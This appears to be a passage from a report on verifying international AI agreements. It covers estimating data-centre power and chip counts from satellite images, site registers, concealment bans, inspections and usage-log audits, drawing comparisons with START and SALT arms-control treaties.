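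In Memphis, Tennessee, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre, but aerial photographs showed 35 in April 2025. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from October shows 12. Outsiders could check the pictures against the number in the permit, much as they could with a number declared under a treaty.

### From fans to power

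Epoch AI estimates a site's power by counting its cooling units and working out each one's capacity from its type, size and number of fans. It then divides the total by a factor that allows for heat from other sources, which gives the power of the computing equipment. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the estimated capacity of seven cooling towers with two large fans each was 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

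Most estimates are rougher. Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure, so an estimate of 100 megawatts probably means somewhere between 70 and 140. Misidentifying the cooling equipment causes much larger errors. When Epoch AI treated the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin as cooling towers, its model gave 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size.

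Careful surveys can also reach different results. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* reports that Epoch AI ranked Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, as the first to reach one gigawatt, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

### From power to chips

Converting power into a number of chips adds more uncertainty. Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros (2024), in *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma*, calculated that each Nvidia H100 chip needs 1,389 watts of power for computing equipment. The chip itself is rated at 700 watts, and the rest goes to the processors, memory, storage and network switches around it. At that rate, 100 megawatts would support about 72,000 chips.

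The H100 is now two generations old. Nvidia reports that racks of its newest chip, Rubin, are already running at cloud companies including Microsoft and Google. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) says each chip draws up to 1.8 or 2.3 kilowatts, depending on a software setting. Hashrate Index, a trade site, gives about 190 or 230 kilowatts for a rack of 72, which is 2.6 or 3.2 kilowatts per chip. The figures in the table add Epoch AI's allowance of 14 per cent for other computing equipment.

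| Chip | Power per chip, with other computing equipment | Chips in 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.4 kW | 72,000 |
| Rubin, efficient setting | 3.0 kW | 33,000 |
| Rubin, fastest setting | 3.6 kW | 27,000 |

Given the error in the power estimate, a site that appears to have 100 megawatts could hold from about 20,000 Rubins to 100,000 H100s. If the 100 megawatts is the supply for the whole site, cooling and other overheads use part of it, leaving enough for 51,000 to 60,000 H100s.

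Power is a poor guide to computing capacity too. New Carlisle has more power than Colossus 2, a newer site in Memphis, but Epoch AI estimates New Carlisle has about a quarter less computing capacity. Horinger has 18 per cent of Colossus 2's power but only 7 per cent of its capacity. These comparisons are partly guesswork, because Epoch AI usually infers the type of chip from who owns the site and which chips that company was buying at the time.

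### What stays indoors

Satellite images don't show which chips are inside a finished building, who is using them or what for. AI companies rent much of their computing power from firms such as Oracle and Amazon, and often keep the arrangements for a particular site secret. The Federation of American Scientists thinks images of unfinished foundations might reveal how many rows of racks the owner plans to install, but little changes outside once the roof is on.

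Amazon's standard data centre can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside, so it reveals less than some other buildings. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that an owner trying to hide a site might build underground, pump the heat into a large body of water or put the data centre inside a power plant. Thermal cameras would make ordinary sites harder to disguise, and HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can record heat at a resolution of 3.5 metres. Heat released into deep water would be much harder to trace.

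### What operators already have to disclose

In the United States, much of the public information about data centres comes from applications for air-quality permits, which diesel generators normally require. These applications often give the number and capacity of the generators, and sometimes the building plans and the owner's name. Backup capacity used to be a fair guide to a site's peak demand, but the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup than they would need to keep everything running.

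Permits are most useful alongside other evidence. Epoch AI had six sources for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Permit records are not available everywhere, because local governments differ in what they publish and national rules differ even more.

The European Union's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy performance every year. It exempts sites that work only for defence or civil protection. An arms control register could hardly copy that exemption, because a rival would probably most want to know about military computing.

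Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, proposes hardware inventory reports based on the itemised lists of nuclear material that states send to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. Operators would list the chips, servers, network equipment and cooling systems at each site and file the list in confidence, which might make companies more willing to comply. She rates the idea's current feasibility as low because no international body has the power to demand such reports.

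### A register of sites

A treaty register could begin with only each site's coordinates, power capacity and type of cooling. Declaring the type of cooling would prevent errors like the one at Fairwater. If an owner declared 100 megawatts, an estimate of 130 from satellite images would be consistent with that, but an estimate of 250 would need an explanation. An unlisted building with the fans, generators and substation of a large data centre would be evidence of a violation, just as an unlisted chip would. Listing the biggest sites would reveal little, since outsiders already find and photograph them, though governments would be more reluctant to list military ones.

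The owner would also need to announce expansions. START counted a silo no later than twelve months after digging began, and a register could count a new data hall at a fixed time after land clearing. Horinger's first building took 20 months from land clearing to operation. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace the record grows by about half in six months, so a register updated twice a year, as New START's was, would be badly out of date.

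Satellites would not detect an owner replacing old chips with new ones. Nvidia's Rubin chip does about 3.5 times as many of the low-precision calculations used in AI as its predecessor, Blackwell, and draws at most 2.3 times the power. An owner could therefore raise a building's computing capacity by half or more without using more power or adding fans. Notices would have to cover these replacements, and inspectors would have to check them.

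### A promise not to hide

Wasil and colleagues suggest supporting satellite monitoring with commitments like those in START, under which the two sides would exchange data and promise not to interfere with each other's satellites. A data-centre version might also ban owners from covering cooling equipment to hide it.

The 1972 pledge against concealment exempted existing building practices. A similar exemption for data centres would cause problems, because it would let Amazon keep using its standard design and let owners in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates keep substations indoors, which they may do to control the temperature. An agreement would probably work better if it allowed such buildings only when the owner declares what the design conceals.

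Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, searched the Alva Myrdal Centre's data on 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 for earlier pledges of this kind. They found ten promises not to interfere with national technical means and seven bans on concealment, all in bilateral treaties. They conclude that a multilateral AI treaty with such a promise would be new. That is true within their data, but the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which 22 states signed, contains both kinds of pledge.

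The United States and the Soviet Union both had satellites to protect, but many countries with large data centres have few or none. Epoch AI's survey suggests that commercial images would let these countries share the benefit of the pledge.

### Could a training site be made to look different?

SALT II exempted some bombers from a limit if they visibly lacked the ability it covered. Negotiators of an AI agreement might want a similar distinction between sites that can train very large models and sites that only run finished ones. The two can look the same from outside because both need power and cooling.

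Chips that train a large model together have to exchange data constantly, so MIRI suggests capping the speed of the connections between groups of chips. A site with slow connections would be functionally different, as a bomber without a bomb bay is. But satellites can't see the indoor cables, and a crew could later install faster ones. Painting the roofs of the slower sites would help an analyst find them, but it wouldn't prove anything about their cables. The B-52's fins were a similar marker, used to identify nuclear-capable aircraft.

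Distance between racks is not a reliable limit either. Patel and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that racks in one cluster should be within 30 metres of its central network equipment, but this is mainly because longer optical links, which do exist, cost more. MIRI would prefer chips that can only run finished models. The specialised chips now on sale would probably be inefficient for training, but a determined government might train models on them anyway.

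Negotiators could avoid the problem by counting every site above a certain size as a training site, much as SALT II counted every launcher at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk as MIRVed. Satellites could check compliance fairly well. But the overcount might be enormous, and companies that used their sites only to run models for customers would object to sharing a limit with companies that trained new ones.

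### Viewing the equipment

An open display of a data hall would have to take place during construction, because the finished roof can't be opened. The owner could leave the floor uncovered for a few days while satellites photographed the layout. The images would show at most how many racks the hall was meant to hold, because the racks arrive later. For one building at Horinger, Epoch AI allows three months after completion for installing the servers.

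The owner might instead run every chip at full load while a thermal satellite passed overhead. This would be a poor check on a limit, because an owner hiding extra capacity could leave some of it switched off. The display would show the minimum amount of equipment at the site, but a monitor checking a limit needs to know the maximum.

Seeing the chips would therefore require inspectors or cameras inside the building. Short-notice visits could work better for racks than for missile launchers, which can be driven away. According to Hashrate Index, a Rubin rack weighs about 4,000 pounds (1.8 tonnes). At 72 chips to a rack, a site with 30,000 chips would have more than 400 racks. An owner with 12 hours' warning could not easily remove them all, though removing ten would be much easier.

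### Small, divided and shared sites

Missile bases were few enough for each side to list and photograph them all. Patel and colleagues drew on data for over 3,500 data centres in North America alone, though many do little AI work. Satellite methods suit sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. Smaller sites may be in ordinary office or industrial buildings without distinctive equipment, and Epoch AI acknowledges that together they could provide significant computing power.

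An owner could also divide the work among several buildings. A 100-megawatt cluster of H100s split among ten buildings would leave about 7,200 chips in each, and none of the buildings would stand out in a satellite survey. Developers also have legitimate reasons to spread out their computing. Patel and colleagues reported in 2024 that OpenAI was planning a training cluster spread over several sites. Analysts can count the launchers in a dispersed missile force, but one site's share of a training run looks like any other computing from outside.

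Civil and military work are equally hard to separate. The same chips can train a medical model or help build a cyberweapon, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out. START required different kinds of bomber to be kept at different bases, and Harack and colleagues likewise recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. Such separation would help with new military data centres, but if a defence ministry rents computing from a cloud company, its work may run in the same building as that of hospitals and banks.

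### Usage records as telemetry

For a data centre, the nearest equivalent to flight-test telemetry is a record of what its chips have been doing. MIRI describes three ways to check such a record:

- Operators could log the chips' activity for later auditing.
- Monitors could re-run some of the logged work on hardware that both sides trust, to see whether the results match.
- Analysts could compare the log with the site's power use and network traffic, after studying samples of harmless work.

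Re-running a random sample of the logged work would be effective at detecting large-scale false entries. If 2 per cent of the entries in a log were false, monitors who re-ran 100 at random would have about an 87 per cent chance of including at least one false entry (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Harack and colleagues propose doing the re-runs in a data centre that both governments have inspected and trust, so that monitors would receive the result without seeing the model or its training data. Nobody has built a data centre for this purpose.

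Sampling would not find work that the operator left out of the log. Under START the other side could check a tape against the missile's broadcast, but data centres broadcast nothing comparable. A trusted meter on the power supply could partly make up for this. If a log accounted for 70 megawatts of computing and the meter showed 95, the unexplained 25 megawatts would be enough for 18,000 H100s. A smaller discrepancy might only mean that the operator had changed the chips' power setting. Wasil and colleagues warn that estimates of computing from energy use are coarse and may detect only large violations.

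Records would also have to arrive much faster than START's tapes, which took weeks, because a cluster of 10,000 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁴ operations in little more than a day. Daley points out that monitors get no warning if they find a banned run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, so he wants chips to report during training.

### What the records would give away

Daley's test case is an agreement in which the United States and China would announce every training run above a set size and let the other side monitor it. The agreement would aim to prevent surprises without capping the size of any run. Both governments would value preventing surprises only if neither expected a small lead to become permanent.

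Even harmless-looking reports could reveal sensitive information. Regular confirmations that a site was following the rules might show how often a laboratory ran experiments, and records of breakdowns might show how reliable a country's computing was. A rival could combine these reports with satellite images, job advertisements and shipping data to help estimate how quickly the country could switch its chips to military work.

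Such leaks drive the cycle Daley fears, in which the host supplies less data and the monitors demand more access. He argues that better monitoring can speed up the cycle and leave less room for agreement, because software that detects a banned run more reliably can also extract more secrets from permitted ones. Domestic opponents can also cite any remaining uncertainty to demand stricter checks. He compares this with the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, when Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, and neither figure came from the scientists.

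The argument is persuasive for detailed logs but less so for a site register. A register would list large buildings that commercial satellites have already photographed, so it would reveal little more as software improves. Usage records would have to be most frequent at the most sensitive sites. A cluster of 100 H100s could report monthly, because it would need months to complete a banned run, but the largest clusters would have to report daily or continuously.

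Daley proposes a remedy he calls filterability. Designers would separate the answer a monitor needs, such as whether a run stayed below the limit, from everything else in the records, and the host could check what the monitors had collected and kept. Testers would also try to extract secrets by asking repeated questions and combining the answers with other data. START did something roughly similar by letting the country testing a missile leave some channels of flight data unexplained.

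Daley concedes that nobody knows whether filtering would work against a government determined to defeat it. Recent research has measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but that is far from a full agreement. No filter could control what intelligence agencies learn from other sources. Daley wants governments, companies and independent scientists to start joint tests before negotiating positions harden. A group of scientific experts spent two decades developing methods that later went into the nuclear test-ban treaty's monitoring system. Daley thinks AI is moving too fast for such a long process and recommends short rounds of testing, beginning with national or unofficial exercises.
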